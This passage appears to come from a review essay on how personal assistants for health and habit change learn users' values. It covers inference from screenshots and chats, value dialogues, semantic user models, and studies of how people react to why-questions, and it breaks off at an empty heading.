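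For a student writing a report on AI and social media, the baseline proposed an outline with sources. DAWN inferred that she switched to social media to cope with difficult work, so it proposed dividing the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. Participants rated 140 proposed actions on a scale from 1 to 7. DAWN's actions scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, against 3.84 for the baseline, a statistically significant difference. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

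So a model of someone's motives can lead to help that the person thinks suits them better. Participants mostly rated proposals, though, and the study did not measure whether their habits changed. When DAWN and the baseline carried out a sample of their proposals, they completed 72.2% of them, and participants rated the work's quality below the middle of the scale. All 35 tasks came from study or work, and the same screenshots would probably contain much less about how participants ate, smoked or exercised.

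*Behavior Latticing* argues against relying on questions because people often struggle to articulate their needs and motives, even when asked. One participant said that an insight expressed something she had often discussed with her spouse but had never put so well. An inference can thus give people words for something they only partly know about themselves, though in this case the participant was also the one who could confirm that the words were right.

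### Values from a month of casual chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used a firmer standard of comparison. They asked 20 people, aged 20 to 29 and recruited through personal and professional networks, to chat with a bot called Day. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over about 24 days, on subjects from cheap chicken recipes to burnout.

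Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's 19 values. Each item describes a person, and participants rated how much that person was like them on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then read each participant's chats and answered the same items on their behalf.

The model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random answers would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. Across the 19 values, the two sets of scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.58. This may overstate how much the model learned about each individual, because values that nearly everyone ranks high or low can account for part of the correlation. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

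When participants saw the two value profiles without labels, 15 of the 20 said the one based on their own questionnaire answers described them better. Of the five who preferred the model's profile, one had misread some of the questions, and another, who is Korean, said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. Questionnaires can also be inaccurate, so a mismatch between the two profiles does not always mean that the model was wrong.

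The most revealing disputes were about subjects the participants had not discussed. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because it treated his silence on the subject as indifference. Another man valued nature very highly and expected the model to infer this from his remarks about meditation, but it also gave nature a 2. A third participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, any impression of her would be based on her job, which was only part of her life.

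In another test, a language model answered five questions in each participant's voice. Two were about society, and the participants wrote the other three, which were questions they might ask to get to know a new friend. The model based its answers on the person's chats, their 19 questionnaire scores, random values, or values meant to be the opposite of theirs. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which of these it was based on.

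| What the model worked from | Wealth and its duties | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

A month of chat gave only slightly better results than 19 numbers from a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes. This small advantage may overstate what the chats added about values, because participants rated content and style together and the chats also showed the model how each person writes. For a designer who only needs a rough profile of someone's values, a questionnaire looks like much less work than reading a month of messages. The chats were more useful for details. One woman said an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights.

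By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues distinguish this belief from accuracy, since a fluent explanation can persuade people even when the inference behind it is poor.

### One person, several sets of values

Day was a single conversation partner, and people show different sides of themselves to different people. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this with 18 participants, who uploaded 79 of their chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The researchers measured what they call "demonstrated values", the values someone expresses within a particular relationship. They do not treat any profile as more authentic than the others.

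Their system splits each chat history into conversations wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. A language model rates how strongly the person expresses each of ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5. If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model records "no data". In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up, the same error as with the man who had not mentioned national security.

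The system then averages the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations. The weight of a rating is

w = (0.2 + 0.8 · I/100) · C/100

where I is how informative the model thinks the conversation is, and C is how clearly it thinks the value comes through, both from 0 to 100. Suppose John tells his running club about a race he trained for, and the model rates achievement at 5, with I = 90 and C = 80. The weight is 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74. A brief exchange about parking gets a 2 for achievement, with I = 10 and C = 40, so its weight is 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.11. The weighted average is 4.6, whereas a plain average would be 3.5. The system therefore depends on the model's judgement of which conversations matter, as well as on its ratings.

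In the first test, a program used the value ratings alone to guess which relationship a conversation came from. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The profiles therefore differ between relationships, but a single conversation is only weak evidence of which relationship it came from.

The second test checked whether participants saw the same differences in themselves. Before seeing any results, they rated their agreement with statements of the form "I show more achievement towards X than Y". When neutral answers were excluded, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference in 71.2% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. This is better evidence than the ratings of DAWN's insights, because participants gave their own view first. But the statements covered only the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the figure doesn't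 show how well the system detects smaller ones.

Many of the differences came from the situation. One participant showed more concern for power and less for benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, and he attributed this to what each role required. Another said that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. If John's assistant read only the running club's messages, it might conclude that he cares mainly about his times. His messages to his family could give a different impression, and neither set would be enough to establish what he wants from exercise.

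The system also missed meaning that wasn't in the text. It took a joke between a participant and his mother at face value, and it lacked the shared photos that explained some apparently threatening messages about a horror film. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. More capable models may get better at recognising jokes, but they still won't have access to unrecorded phone calls.

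### What other people's preferences can tell an assistant

When an assistant has little data about a person, it can use what is true of people in general. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* with an assistant that offers help without being asked. They used a language model to simulate a week of activities for 1,000 fictional people, with backgrounds based on US census statistics. The simulated people's reactions to the assistant's suggestions provided about 100,000 examples for training a small model.

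The researchers sorted preferences into five dimensions: when to interrupt, which areas of life to prioritise, how much the assistant may do on its own, how it should communicate, and how it should adapt to different settings. These are mostly preferences about how the assistant should help. Only the preferences about which areas of life to prioritise come close to values in Chen's sense, for example when someone puts saving energy above convenience.

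In a study by Xuan and colleagues, 34 people compared pairs of responses to everyday situations and chose the personalised one 62% of the time. They often explained their choices by the same dimensions, especially timing, control and style, but wanted different things within each one. The researchers conclude that learning from a population can identify the dimensions people care about but can't fully determine what each user prefers within them. The first half of this conclusion is less surprising because the researchers had taken the dimensions from earlier studies of real users and built them into the training data.

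The results also depended heavily on which model simulated the users. The trained assistant's decisions about when to intervene matched the simulated users' wishes 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1, which had generated the training data, simulated them, compared with 54.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% for Llama 3.1. Adding more simulated people stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 1,000, possibly because the extra ones repeated preferences already in the data.

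The researchers used feedback to learn each person's direction. Participants rated every suggestion for qualities such as timing and respect for their autonomy, and could add a comment. Those whose assistant adapted to this feedback gave higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than those with a fixed assistant, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. John's assistant might learn from population data that people who skip workouts often differ over whether they want encouragement or to be left alone, but it would still have to find out which he prefers.

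### Conversation as data and conversation as exchange

Yun's and Koo's studies both used messages that participants had written for their own purposes, to a chatbot or to people they knew. A program later inferred the participants' values from these messages without involving them. In the kind of conversation Chen and colleagues propose, the user knows what the assistant is trying to find out and helps reach the conclusion by stating a value or confirming one that the assistant suggests.

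Suppose John texts his sister, "I really should swim more." The message might express a real goal, or John might be making polite conversation because his sister has just taken up swimming. More messages could make one reading more likely. If the assistant were talking with John, it could ask whether he wants swimming in his plan, and he could say yes or explain that he was only being friendly. His answer might still be mistaken, since people can misjudge their own values, but it would address what the assistant needs to know.

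Language models have weakened the second premise but not overturned it. They can often find the reason for a skipped run if someone wrote it down, and they can infer something about a person's values from ordinary chat, though this reduces the person's privacy. The results so far are not nearly good enough for an assistant to plan someone's life around them.

These studies also mostly concern the person as they are now. Yun and colleagues told participants to answer the questionnaire as they were, not as they would like to be. Koo and colleagues measured what people expressed to others. The insights in *Behavior Latticing* sometimes include an aspiration, as with a participant who wanted to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when short of time. The researchers asked whether such statements were accurate and deep, but did not ask separately whether people wanted to close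 the gap between aspiration and behaviour, which is the main question for a behaviour-support assistant.

One of Yun's participants volunteered this kind of information. She had given caring for nature a 5, and the model had given it a 2. When she saw the difference, she said that she did care a lot but wasn't doing much about it. To help her, an assistant would need to know about both the concern reflected in her 5 and the behaviour reflected in the model's 2.

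Showing people what a model has inferred about their values can change their own answers. One man had rated national security at 5, but after reading the model's explanation for its rating of 2, he decided the model was right because he never thought about the subject. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If designers want a user's own view, the assistant should ask for it before showing what it has inferred.

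## How an alignment dialogue works

The fifth premise in the argument for asking is that conversation lets users report changes an assistant can't see. But a report improves the assistant's support only if the assistant works out how the change affects its plans and stores the report in a form it can reuse.

### Three things that should match

Chen and colleagues define misalignment through three comparisons:

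- **Support and needs.** The assistant's support should match what John needs or wants. It doesn't if the assistant keeps reminding him of a schedule he has given up.
- **User model and self-model.** The stored information should match John's own understanding of himself. It doesn't if the assistant has recorded that he cycles to work for his health, when he does it for the environment.
- **Actual and desired behaviour.** John's behaviour should match what he wants to be doing. It doesn't if he skips a run that he still wants to do.

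In Chen's thesis, alignment aims to provide suitable support and relies on an accurate user model to do so. A gap between actual and desired behaviour triggers a dialogue.

The assistant can't inspect John's view of himself, so it can never be certain that the second and third comparisons hold. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrate on the first, which they say encompasses the other two, though this is not quite accurate. When the assistant suggests cycling to work for the wrong reason, the support suits John even though the user model is wrong. John may also skip a run after getting exactly the reminder he asked for. Chen and colleagues included the cycling case among six scenarios for their focus groups, but they labelled it "accidentally correct support" and did not assign it to any of the three types.

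### Why support stops fitting

The assistant decides how to support the user by reasoning from the user model. Chen and colleagues identify three main causes of misalignment: faulty reasoning, a user model that was wrong from the start, and later changes. These changes can be in the user's context (outside circumstances such as the weather), internal state (such as stress or illness) or desired behaviour.

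Any of these causes could lead John to ignore the same prompt to go for a run, but each calls for a different response.

| Cause | What happened | What should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reasoning | The user model says John hates running in the rain, but the program ignored the forecast | The program's rules |
| User model wrong from the start | John asked to get fitter, and the assistant recorded that he likes running | The stored preference |
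| Change in context | It is a friend's birthday | Tonight's plan |
| Change in internal state | John has a cold | Plans until he recovers |
| Change in desired behaviour | John now wants to swim | The stored goal |

The fifth premise is strongest for the last row. An assistant could get the birthday from John's calendar and might detect his cold from his heart rate, but a change of mind often doesn't show clearly in the data until he acts on it. The premise is weakest for faulty reasoning. John can complain about being sent out in the rain, but he can't tell whether the assistant lacked the information or failed to use it. If the assistant responds by recording again that he hates the rain, it will make the same mistake on the next wet evening.

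### From a missed run to an updated user model

Either side can start an alignment dialogue. John might start one because he wants different support. The assistant might start one because he has missed a session or done something unexpected, or because it is time for a regular check-in.

The next stage, which Chen and colleagues call the support conversation, deals with the immediate problem. John and the assistant might reschedule the run or cancel it, or the assistant might try to persuade him to go. The dialogue can end there if he agrees, or if more persuasion would only annoy him.

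Otherwise the assistant can move on to a user-model conversation, in which it asks about John's reasons and what matters to him. It then either updates the user model or drops the subject.

Suppose John says he isn't running because it's raining. Cancelling the run solves tonight's problem, but the assistant may have the same conversation next week. If it asks what bothers him about the rain, he might say that he hates being cold and wet. The assistant can then record that running in the rain conflicts with his comfort, and consider whether the same is true of cycling. The extra question is useful mainly because the answer can apply to other situations, though users don't always welcome being asked.

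The two conversations often overlap. In John's original dialogue, he complained about his schedule and the assistant asked whether he had lost his motivation, which is a question about the user model. He answered by asking for swimming, which determined both what the assistant should suggest next and what it should store. If a designer treated the two conversations as separate forms, the assistant would have to ask him for the same information twice.

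It is also unclear when the assistant should stop asking. Chen regards this as unsolved, because the assistant needs some way to tell whether it knows enough to choose its support or brief a human coach. The answer "I hate the rain" may be enough to plan this evening but not the whole winter. Chen chose not to base the contents of the user model on an existing theory of values or behaviour, because a fixed list might narrow the conversation too early. But without a list, the assistant has no obvious way to check that an answer is complete.

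### What a semantic user model contains

The semantic user models behind this design link activities to the values they promote or demote. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) derives norms for a person's behaviour from actions, values and context. *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2022) builds on this work and arranges activities in a tree with two kinds of branches. One kind links an activity to different ways of doing it, such as taking the bus as a way of going to work. The other links an activity to its parts, such as buying a ticket as part of taking the bus. The model also records what the user can do, so that the assistant can identify where help is needed.

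For John, running and swimming would be two ways of exercising, and packing a towel would be part of swimming. Suppose he rates the importance of health at 9 out of 10, friendship at 8 and comfort at 6. A simple way to compare activities, used here only as an illustration, is to add the ratings of the values an activity promotes and subtract the ratings of those it demotes.

| Activity | Promotes | Demotes | Score |
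| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running alone, dry evening | Health | – | 9 |
| Running alone, wet evening | Health | Comfort | 3 |
| Swimming alone, wet evening | Health | – | 9 |
| Running with his club, wet evening | Health, friendship | Comfort | 11 |

The rain changes one link in the model, which makes swimming a better suggestion than a solo run. But if John runs partly to see his friends, the club run is a better suggestion than swimming, even in the rain. An assistant that had recorded only the health benefit would suggest that he swim alone.

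### One remark in the 2024 prototype

Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*, present a prototype that connects such a dialogue to a user model and a source of medical knowledge. They designed it mainly for people with type 2 diabetes. Their example is a user called Pedro, who says "I love walking." The prototype handles his remark in five steps:

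1. **Dialogue.** A program with hand-written rules manages the conversation in which Pedro makes the remark.
2. **Information extraction.** Software turns the sentence into a triple, which is a statement made up of a subject, a predicate and an object: Pedro – like – walking. It can combine triples into larger structures that also record the context of the conversation.
3. **User knowledge graph.** The system adds the triple to a network of statements about Pedro. These cover his preferences, values and circumstances, as well as health data such as his weight and blood sugar.
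4. **Domain knowledge graph.** A second network contains general knowledge about diabetes, including which treatments tend to suit which patients.
5. **Reasoning engine.** The system compares Pedro's health data with the medical knowledge to choose a type of intervention, such as more physical activity. It then uses his preferences, values and context to choose a specific activity, such as a walk with his family instead of a trip to the gym.

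The triple keeps only part of what Pedro said. "Love" has become "like", and the statement records a preference, not a value or a goal. Pedro might love walking because it gives him time with his family, or he might already walk for two hours a day and want help with his diet. The assistant would need to ask more questions to find out.

Medical knowledge first determines what type of help Pedro needs, and his own wishes then mainly determine its form. This order is sensible for a diabetes patient with high blood sugar, but it is closer to what Gabriel calls aligning with a person's interests than to starting from what the person wants to become.

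The researchers demonstrated the prototype at a conference in 2024, where visitors could talk to it and watch the knowledge graphs change. Chen and colleagues report that the audience reacted positively and that some people wanted to help improve the user graph, and they conclude that the prototype showed the system's potential. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but the researchers report no figures on how often the software extracted the right triple or whether its recommendations suited anyone. They planned to test it with users simulated by a language model, but the 2026 thesis still lists this as future work.

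The studies in Chen's thesis also tested alignment dialogues only in imagined or simulated situations, and she says it remains an open question how the dialogues would perform while people are making real decisions about their lives. The fifth premise is therefore supported by a working design, but not by a trial in which an assistant followed someone's changing needs over several months.

### Building a user model by asking

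Berka and colleagues studied whether people could build a semantic user model by talking to software. They tested this on navigation for people with visual impairments, who differ widely in how they travel. For example, some cross a street only at traffic lights, and people with guide dogs need different information from those with white canes.

Seven people took part in the first round. The software asked about their journeys, the steps involved, the values each step promoted or demoted, and where they would like help. The conversations were in Czech, and an experimenter typed the participants' answers because automatic speech recognition for Czech was unreliable.

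The software repeatedly checked its understanding, which participants found slow and annoying. In one excerpt, it asked five questions to establish a single link, that searching for a tram stop promotes the participant's independence. The average usability score was 38 out of 100, which counts as unacceptable on the scale the researchers used.

Participants also misunderstood what "value" meant in the software. One named the presence of a friend as a value that swimming promoted, but probably meant that having a friend there made swimming better. Others named negative things, such as fear, so a "negative" effect on the value could be a benefit. The software could record these answers, but an assistant that reasoned from them might give the wrong advice.

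The researchers simplified the model for the second round, which had eight participants. The questions covered routes to a doctor and a restaurant instead of activities in general, and the software offered a list of seven values: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time management and wealth. Participants had a short tutorial. They spoke English, and automatic speech recognition replaced the experimenter.

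The average usability score rose to 60, which is marginally acceptable. Participants described about as many activities as before and seemed less confused about the structure of the model, but they did not rate the questions as less confusing. The researchers had changed the language, the questions and the speech recognition at once, and had tested different people, so we can't tell which change helped.

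Across the two rounds, the researchers found misunderstandings at four levels:

1. The user misunderstands how the dialogue and the user model are organised.
2. The user misunderstands a concept, such as "value".
3. The user doesn't know how to answer, for instance by giving several answers when the software accepts one at a time.
4. The software misunderstands the user's words.

Problems at one level often led to problems further down the list. Someone who doesn't know what a value is will hardly know what sort of answer to give, and a long, hesitant answer is harder for the software to interpret. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the structure and concepts of the user model before working on the conversation.

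The software's checks missed some errors. It transcribed "by foot" as "buy food", and participants sometimes confirmed a wrong entry because they didn't notice the mistake or didn't want to bother correcting it. This weakens the claim that users can convey their values to an assistant directly. Even when people say what they mean, the assistant has to interpret their words using its own concepts and software, and their confirmation doesn't guarantee that the result is right.

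The list of seven values made the questions easier but limited what people could say. In the first round, some participants had named things like knowing the route, which the researchers grouped as "information access". They left this out of the list because they thought people wanted information to stay safe or save time. That may usually be true, but it was the researchers' interpretation. A more detailed user model can represent a person better, but it is harder for that person to understand and help build.

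### What a language model changes

A language model could remove many of the problems at the third and fourth levels. It can handle long or hesitant answers, and people don't have to learn which phrases it accepts. In the 2024 prototype, it could replace the hand-written dialogue rules and the software that extracts triples, without changes to the two graphs or the reasoning engine.

*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a system of this kind for people with emotional problems. It detects values in their free-text replies, so they don't have to choose from a list. But the system still sorts these values into 20 categories, and one of them, personal security, includes both good health and a comfortable life. For John, health and comfort conflict on a wet evening, and a user model with only this category could not represent that.

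The system also has a different aim from an alignment dialogue, which is supposed to find out what John values before anyone tries to strengthen those values. The system's dialogues are compared by how strongly they explore and reinforce positive values.

A more radical design would drop the graph. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) represents a person's values as ten numbers, based on Schwartz's theory, that change with the situation. It models P(A | C, V), the probability of an action A given the context C and the values V. The context includes the immediate situation and long-term memory, such as past preferences.

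Such a model might predict quite well that John will stay at home when it rains. But the ten numbers don't show that rain makes running uncomfortable, or that he puts up with it for the sake of his friends. In a graph, he could correct a wrong link without changing anything else. With this model, he could add a note to the memory, but he couldn't easily tell how much difference it would make. A developer would also find it harder to tell whether a bad suggestion came from a wrong fact about John or a fault in the reasoning.

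A middle course is to store plain-language statements, as the general user model that works from screenshots does. John could read and edit these. But the list could include both "John runs for his health" and "John runs to see his friends" without showing whether the second corrects the first or adds to it. A graph does not settle that automatically either, but it gives the software an explicit place to record the answer.

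Chen thinks language models could make alignment dialogues richer, as long as designers preserve the dialogues' purpose and structure. She warns that these models are hard to steer reliably and can give contradictory answers to similar prompts. Their fluency may also make false confirmation worse. Most people would notice "buy food" in a description of their route if they were paying attention, but a wrong statement such as "you run because you value achievement" sounds plausible enough to accept without much thought.

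### Who starts the conversation

Even an assistant that talks well can learn about a change only if someone starts the conversation. John may not bother, because ignoring a reminder takes less effort than explaining what is wrong with it. He also may not realise that his needs have changed until he has missed several weeks.

To start a conversation when John misses a workout, the assistant has to know that he missed it, either from behavioural data such as his step count or from John himself. It also has to know what he planned, because a Tuesday without exercise is non-adherence only if he meant to exercise that day. So although Chen and colleagues' design makes conversation the ultimate source of information about John's values, it often relies on a record of his behaviour to show when to ask.

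Behavioural data can also help the assistant act before anything goes wrong. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) proposes an agent that groups similar social situations and looks for patterns in how the user behaved and which values were affected. If John broke his diet at the last three birthday parties, the agent could raise the subject before the fourth. He could then say whether he wants help resisting the cake or would rather make an exception. But the prediction comes from past situations, so it may be wrong if John's circumstances or values have changed.

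Some changes don't show in the data. John might keep running three times a week after he has come to dislike it, or continue cycling to work for a reason the assistant has recorded incorrectly. Because his behaviour matches the plan, nothing prompts the assistant to ask about it. Chen notes a related limitation of her own studies, in which the dialogues started from missed tasks, such as going to the gym, without first covering the purpose of those tasks. If John joined the gym to lose weight and now goes to see his friends, his attendance record may look the same.

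Regular check-ins can catch such changes without tracking. If the assistant asks every four weeks and changes are equally likely on any day, it will learn of a change two weeks later on average, assuming John mentions it. Weekly check-ins would cut the average delay to three and a half days, but John would have to answer four times as often, usually to say that nothing had changed.

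## How people respond when asked for their reasons

An assistant that learns by asking needs its users to keep answering. Users who feel judged by its questions may answer very briefly or delete the app. Chen's group studied reactions to such questions twice, first by showing people written conversations and later by having a chatbot question people about their own goals.

### What 13 readers made of John's conversations

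Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups, with seven and six participants (average age 26). Participants read six episodes about John, in this version a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure. In the episodes, it rains on a day he planned to run, he is too tired to exercise, he wants pizza and beer on his birthday, he gets bored with his schedule, he cycles to work for a reason the assistant doesn't know, and he refuses to go to the gym while the assistant keeps insisting. Each episode came with one or two versions of the conversation, and participants discussed which they would prefer if they were John.

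Chen reproduces the conversations in her thesis. In the shorter version of the rain episode, the assistant learns that John won't exercise outdoors in the rain and suggests a workout at home. In the longer version, it keeps asking until he says that getting wet is uncomfortable. It then asks, "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" John says no, because exercising indoors gives him both, and the assistant again suggests a workout at home.

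Most participants did not prefer the versions that probed further. They found the extra questions annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood why the assistant was asking. One said that the question about comfort and health "just gives me guilt". In the birthday episode, the assistant tells John it knows that enjoyment is also important to him, and participants found such remarks sarcastic or passive-aggressive. In the cycling episode, it asks whether convenience is important to him so that it can register this, and one participant couldn't see what the question was for. Another participant, though, chose the second version of a conversation because the assistant was trying to understand their reasoning.

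These reactions may have more to do with how the assistant asked than with the subject of values. Its question about comfort and health sounds like an accusation, and it misreads John, who wants both. Asking "What bothers you about the rain?" might have led to the same information without offending anyone. The format also put the longer version at a disadvantage because both versions end with the same workout, so participants saw the effort of the extra questions but not the later benefit.

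Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Values are abstract, people aren't used to discussing them with software, and the conversation may have become personal too quickly or at a bad moment. A request for reasons can also sound like a demand for justification, especially from an assistant that talks like a person and might seem to have opinions about John's behaviour.

Participants asked why the system didn't just learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspected that this question reflected a vague public belief that machine learning can pick up everything automatically. But people could also ask it simply because they would rather not answer questions. Some people criticised tracking too, including a participant who remarked that the assistant seemed to notice everything the user did.

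### How wording and expectations shape feelings

The researchers used the participants' remarks to build a model of how a conversation affects the user. What the assistant says can change how users feel about themselves, for example by making them feel guilty, judged or punished. It can also change how they feel about the assistant, which may seem rude, confusing or unhelpful. The effect depends on the wording and the user.

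The birthday episode shows how much an assistant's wording can affect people's reactions. In one version, the assistant makes a reasonable offer to adjust John's meals before the party, but introduces it with "since you are going to have unhealthy food" and calls the new meals a "bland diet". One participant heard a judgement in the first phrase, and the second sounded like a punishment.

Users differ in their knowledge of computers, expectations, preferences and circumstances. John has just said that he won't run because of the rain, so he expects the assistant to understand that he won't cycle either, and he gets annoyed when it suggests cycling. Someone who knows how such software works may realise that the assistant asks about values to improve its later suggestions. One participant realised this and still thought the questions weren't user-friendly, so explaining their purpose may clear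 up users' confusion and still leave them irritated.

The researchers inferred these characteristics from what people said and did not measure them, so the model is a set of hypotheses to test. It led to the following advice:

- Respond to a missed goal with empathy, for instance by acknowledging that the user is tired.
- Suggest alternatives, such as moving a workout to another day.
- Give factual explanations with advice.
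- Choose words carefully, and avoid framing a lapse as a failure.
- Know when to start a conversation and when to drop it.
- Adapt the style of support to the user.

The last two points are hard to turn into fixed rules. One participant wanted the assistant to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days. Another wanted it to move the workout without asking. A third would uninstall an app that kept going after being told to stop. One participant suggested letting users choose between a tough trainer and an empathetic one, so that the assistant would not have to guess which they preferred.

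### From the rain to John's comfort

The group's next study used laddering, an interview technique from personality psychology that researchers use to find out what people need from a product and why. The interviewer starts with a concrete feature of a situation (an attribute), asks what follows from it (a consequence), and keeps asking until the person names a value. John might start with the rain, then mention getting cold and wet, and finally name comfort.

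The method depends on linking each question to the previous answer. If John says that he would get wet, a good interviewer asks what is so bad about getting wet. The interviewer also has to notice when John has no further reason to give. If he has said that he likes to be comfortable, asking why comfort matters will probably make him repeat himself.

### Three ways of asking 234 people

For *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (2025), Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues recruited 234 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant told a chatbot about one health goal and three situations that might make it hard to keep to. The chatbot picked one situation at random and asked about it in one of three ways.

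| Form | Questions | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why-questions, inspired by laddering | "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?" Then: "Why is it important to you?" Then: "What feeling does it give you?" Finally: "Why is that?" | Free text |
| Focused questions | "What social aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" Then the same question about contextual aspects, and again about personal values, with a definition of each | Free text |
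| Multiple choice | The same as the focused questions | Options from lists |

The chatbot then inserted the participant's answers into a template to make a recap. Participants rated how accurately and completely the recap described their reasons. They also rated the conversation and their emotions, including authentic pride, which is associated with a sense of accomplishment.

| Average rating | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
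| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |

Participants who chose from lists rated their recaps as significantly less complete than participants who answered focused questions did. (The paper's conclusion attributes lower completeness to the open-ended general questions, but its own figures contradict this.) The content of the lists may be partly responsible, and a better list might close some of the gap. The nine values included excitement, security and self-respect, but not health or comfort. John could have ticked "precipitation" as a contextual aspect, but he couldn't have said that he hates being uncomfortable.

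Some choices also made little sense. One participant, whose goal was to go to the gym, selected "contact frequency" (how often people are in touch with each other) while discussing being ill. The assistant could store this answer, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the participant's social life had kept them from the gym.

Accuracy ratings were high and did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants were judging a recap of their own words, so a chatbot could score well without understanding anything. No group judged an account of their reasons that software had inferred from behavioural data, so the experiment can help a designer choose between questions but can't show that asking works better than observing.

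Participants rated the conversation itself significantly lower when it used why-questions than when it used focused questions. This difference came from participants with at least a bachelor's degree, whose average ratings were 4.02 for why-questions and 4.42 for focused questions. Those with only a high-school education rated why-questions higher, at 4.43 compared with 4.25. Chen and colleagues suggest that the focused questions may be harder to interpret for people without a degree, which is plausible for a phrase like "contextual aspects". But only 41 people with a high-school education answered either kind of open question, so this needs checking. Every group's average was close to the middle of the scale, so no form of questioning was popular.

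### Pride, shame and guilt

The researchers had expected why-questions to cause stronger negative emotions because they might sound judgemental, but the form of questioning had no significant effect on shame or guilt. Both depended on how prone participants were to shame in general, which they had reported before the conversation. An assistant could therefore ask two people a question in the same words and leave one feeling much worse than the other.

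The questions may still affect shame or guilt. Both were slightly higher after why-questions, and with fewer than about 80 people in each group, the experiment would probably have failed to detect real differences of that size more than half the time. The researchers also measured these emotions only after the conversation. They can compare the groups because people were assigned at random, but they can't tell how much of the guilt came from talking to the chatbot and how much people already felt about their habits.

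People reported significantly less authentic pride after why-questions than after focused questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking why something matters may seem to challenge the importance of the person's goal. Another explanation is that only the why-question group had to describe and explain a feeling about the situation shortly before rating their emotions. People who had just written about feeling lazy or disappointed might well report less pride. The finding is also fragile, because the estimated effect was only twice its standard error and the researchers tested seven outcomes.

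Reactions could be stronger in everyday use. Participants discussed lapses they anticipated, not a workout they had skipped that evening, and Chen thinks they probably felt less judged as a result. Participants who considered their situation more realistic rated the conversation lower, which is slight evidence for this. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people who don't mind explaining one lapse may mind having to explain them repeatedly.

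### How much the answers revealed

The researchers marked the free-text answers that contained information the participant had not already given, then counted how many of these mentioned a personal value. Multiplying the percentage of answers that were marked by the percentage of marked answers that mentioned a value gives the share of all answers that contributed a new value.

| Question | Answers with new information | Share of those that mention a value | Share of all answers |
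| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What factors influence your choice? | 83% | 3% | 2% |
| Why is it important? | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| What feeling does it give you? | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| Why is that? | 27% | 29% | 8% |
| Which personal values contribute? (focused) | 51% | 30% | 15% |

By the fourth question, only 27% of answers contained anything new. Participants may have run out of reasons, got tired of answering, or not known what "that" referred to. The chatbot asked the same fixed questions whatever people had said, so someone who had explained in the first answer that they were ill would still have been asked why that was important. The drop therefore shows the limits of a fixed script, and a laddering interviewer, who based each question on the previous answer, might have learned more.

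Chen and colleagues conclude that specific questions are more likely to get the information the assistant wants. This is clearly true of social circumstances, which came up in 48% of informative answers to the direct question and in at most 10% of informative answers to any why-question. The case is weaker for values, because "Why is it important to you?" brought out a new value about as often as a direct question about values did. Neither question worked well, and about five in six answers to the direct question revealed no new value, although some of those participants may have mentioned one earlier in the conversation.

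About 15% of answers to the why-questions explained why the person had set the goal rather than why they might fail to keep to it, because "it" in the question could refer to either. Chen and colleagues regard these answers as off target but still informative. They may be especially useful to a behaviour-support assistant because they give the purpose behind a goal, which Chen later said her dialogues had not asked about first.

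People often arrived at their values through practical outcomes. One wanted to be able "to take care of my beloved ones", which reflects much of what matters to that person. Other outcomes, such as going to jail for negligence, did not reflect a value in this way. The researchers also looked at which topics tended to follow each other. They recommend starting with the obstacle and the user's priorities, then discussing outcomes, obligations and feelings, and asking about values last. For John, this would mean talking about the rain and what happens when he runs in it before asking what matters to him.

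The evidence for this route is thin, though the route sounds sensible. Values followed social information 43% of the time, but only about four people mentioned social circumstances in their first answer. The fixed order of the questions also affected the result, because the chatbot always asked next why "it" was important, which prompts people to name a value.

### Language models as interviewers

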